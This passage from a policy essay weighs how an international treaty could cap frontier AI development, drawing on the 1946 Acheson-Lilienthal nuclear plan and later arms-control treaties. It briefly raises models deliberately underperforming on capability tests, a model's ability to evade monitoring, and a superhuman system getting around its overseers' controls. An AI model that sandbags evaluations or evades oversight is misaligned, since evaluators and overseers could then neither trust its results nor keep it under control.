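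Comparing companies is also a problem because scores vary with the test data and with how each developer divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. This is fairly easy to correct, for example by scoring models per character, but a company would have to ask its rivals for the correction, and they might gain by refusing.

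### What a limit has to measure

A limit on AI development fails if what it measures doesn't track harm, because developers can keep to the limit and still build something dangerous. It also fails if outsiders can't check the measurement, because developers can then ignore the limit. The measures that track harm most closely tend to be the hardest to check.

| Measure | How well it tracks harm | Can outsiders check it? | Cheapest way around it |
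|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in one place | Loosely | Yes, for large sites | Spread the chips or hide them |
| Operations used in training | Less well each year | Yes at declared sites, once new equipment is ready | Find a more efficient method |
| Perplexity | Only for the first stage of training | Only with access to the raw model | Worsen the score, or improve the model afterwards |
| Tests of the finished model | Most closely | Only with access to the model, and only if it performs honestly | Hide abilities during the test |

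Developers normally want their models to score as well as possible on capability tests. A limit on capability would reverse that incentive, so inspectors would have to detect deliberately low scores, which is hard when nobody knows the best a model can do. A limit on the number of chips avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on how a model performs on tests.

Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would make the limit harder to game, but the last measure depends on the company's internal records. A treaty between rivals probably has to set its legal limit on chips and training operations, and use tests to show when to lower it. Companies that trust one another a little more could try the broader set of measures first.

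A limit on models also allows research to continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, objects that developers would keep accumulating better algorithms, and that a rival who stole them could end the arrangement. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years under the limit each chip could do as much training as 36 chips do today, and anyone who broke the limit could advance very quickly.

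### The plan of 1946

Governments considered joint control of nuclear technology just after the Second World War. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy, and the US State Department needed a position for it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee assigned to prepare it. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. One of the consultants was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

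The report by Lilienthal's group, published that March, argued that inspection alone could not make a ban on atomic weapons safe. Building a reactor and building a bomb required mostly the same steps. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to judge what its government intended to do with them. This would take a very large number of inspectors, and they would intrude everywhere. The group also doubted that talented scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work, and feared that an agency without such scientists would fall behind the people it was watching.

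The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would also do its own research to keep its staff at the forefront of the field. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine, under licence. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant that the authority didn't run would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not need to establish its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country could gain a large lead by seizing those on its own soil, and any seizure would warn the others.

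The group's line between safe and dangerous activities relied partly on "denaturing", or adding other isotopes to nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Denaturing turned out to be a much weaker safeguard for plutonium than the consultants had hoped. Any AI agreement that exempts "safe" models also risks drawing the line in the wrong place.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept international control of the dangerous activities but added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three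 months, and the veto would stay.

In December ten members of the commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not pass the Security Council against Soviet opposition, and the talks faded over the next two years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Acheson and Lilienthal disliked Baruch's demand on the veto, and some historians blame it for the plan's failure. But Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. To accept the plan, he would have had to stop that programme and admit foreigners to a closed country, while the United States kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Most of these terms were already in the original report, so it would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes.

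The order of steps would cause trouble for AI, as it did in 1946. A leading country will want working inspections before it gives up its lead, while a trailing country will fear that inspections will keep it behind. Shared access to an international developer's models might ease that fear, but only if the leader handed over something valuable early. The main difference from 1946 is that neither the United States nor China has a monopoly, so neither would be asking the other to forgo a weapon that only one of them had.

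### Is there a precedent?

Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which great powers held back a potent new weapon without having a substitute. If they are right, a cap on AI development would require a kind of restraint that arms control has never achieved.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 fits their claim. It bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and both superpowers already had missiles that could deliver the same warheads faster and more accurately. The Soviet Union tested and deployed a missile that would carry its warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit, and American officials decided that this did not break the treaty.

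The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted the superpowers' development of a major technology for 30 years. It limited each of them to two missile-defence sites, which they cut to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. It also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each superpower used satellites and other national intelligence to verify the other's compliance.

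However, they had a substitute for missile defences, since each could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The defences of the time also worked badly, and the United States closed its only site in 1976, a few months after completing it. When space-based defences seemed more promising in the 1980s, the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow tests of them, but met strong resistance in the Senate. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers. American restraint lasted about as long as the technology looked unattractive, which supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument.

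Limits on nuclear tests may be the best counterexample. Between 1990 and 1996, the Soviet Union, the United States and China each stopped exploding nuclear devices, and they kept to this for more than a quarter of a century. A worldwide network of sensors, built for a test-ban treaty that never entered into force, can detect all but very small explosions. A radically new warhead is hard to develop without test explosions, so the halt was a verifiable limit on improving the most powerful weapon in existence. Still, all three countries hardly needed the improvements they gave up, because they kept large arsenals of proven warheads and could study them with computer simulations.

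Other candidates have similar weaknesses. The naval treaties limited battleships, the most prized weapons of their day, but left navies free to develop aircraft that could sink those ships. The 1987 missile treaty left both sides with missiles launched from aircraft and ships. The biological weapons ban covered development but had no verification, and the Soviet Union ignored it.

The claim therefore still stands, but it is difficult to refute. At least two major powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and these can substitute for almost anything else. Only a limit on nuclear weapons themselves could clearly count against the claim, and there have been few attempts to set one. Because there is no precedent, we know that such agreements are rare but not whether they would fail.

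Whether AI has a substitute depends on what an agreement would forbid. A cap on superintelligence would leave armies with today's AI and nuclear deterrence. A government might accept these as enough for its security unless it feared that superintelligence could disarm it. Scher and colleagues would add that a weapon likely to kill its owner isn't worth having. In the earlier model, a state that believed them would see no gain from cheating and would need little policing, while a state that expected to keep control of the system would see an enormous gain. The feasibility of a cap may depend more on what leaders believe about the technology than on the record of past treaties.

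### Sovereignty, power and lost benefits

A strict cap would require great powers to accept at home the kind of inspections they have mostly imposed on others. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that secrecy matters more for cyber weapons than for explosives, because a rival who learns of a software flaw can repair it, while counting bombs doesn't make them less effective. The best available response to these concerns is to inspect only the size of training runs, using the confidential methods described earlier. Scher and colleagues would also leave decisions to a small council of states, so that the United States and China would not answer to a world agency. An international monopoly would require members to give up much more, since they would no longer control the most advanced technology in their own territory.

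Joint control could also concentrate power dangerously. Whoever directed the only organisation allowed to build frontier AI might use it against everyone else, and no competitor could resist. Even a cap gives governments new powers to track researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good defence of a halt, under which nobody builds such a system, but a much weaker defence of a monopoly that would go on to build one. Members could keep parts of the system in different countries, much as Lilienthal's group wanted to spread the plants, and require several governments to approve each use. However, a system more capable than its overseers might get around such controls.

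The lost benefits would be large too. People could keep current AI, but they might wait decades for medicines or scientific discoveries that better models would have produced. If each year of delay loses 1 unit of value and a catastrophe would lose 1,000, delay is worthwhile when each year of it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Scher and colleagues start from a chance of extinction of around 10%, so they need only a modest improvement each year to justify waiting. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that safety research will stall without more advanced models to study, will use the same calculation and conclude that delay is not worthwhile.

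### Covert projects

A cap can make cheating more tempting, because a secret project could secure a lasting lead over rivals that have stopped, whereas rivals that are still racing would soon catch up. A halt that only some countries observed would be even weaker. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps two years. Raschka's later estimate of a three-month gap suggests that an American pause would now gain even less time.

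Supporters of a cap can reply that a hidden project would be slow. With a hundredth of an open project's chips, it would need about a year to do what the open project did in four days. It would also have to recruit researchers who might reveal its existence. These handicaps would be smaller if the project began with stolen weights or if its AI systems did most of the research.

International ownership doesn't prevent theft. In the early 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany formed a joint company, Urenco, to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, copied its designs and took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An international AI developer would have to guard its model weights, which are much easier to carry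 than a centrifuge and which a thief could use as soon as they had enough chips to run them.
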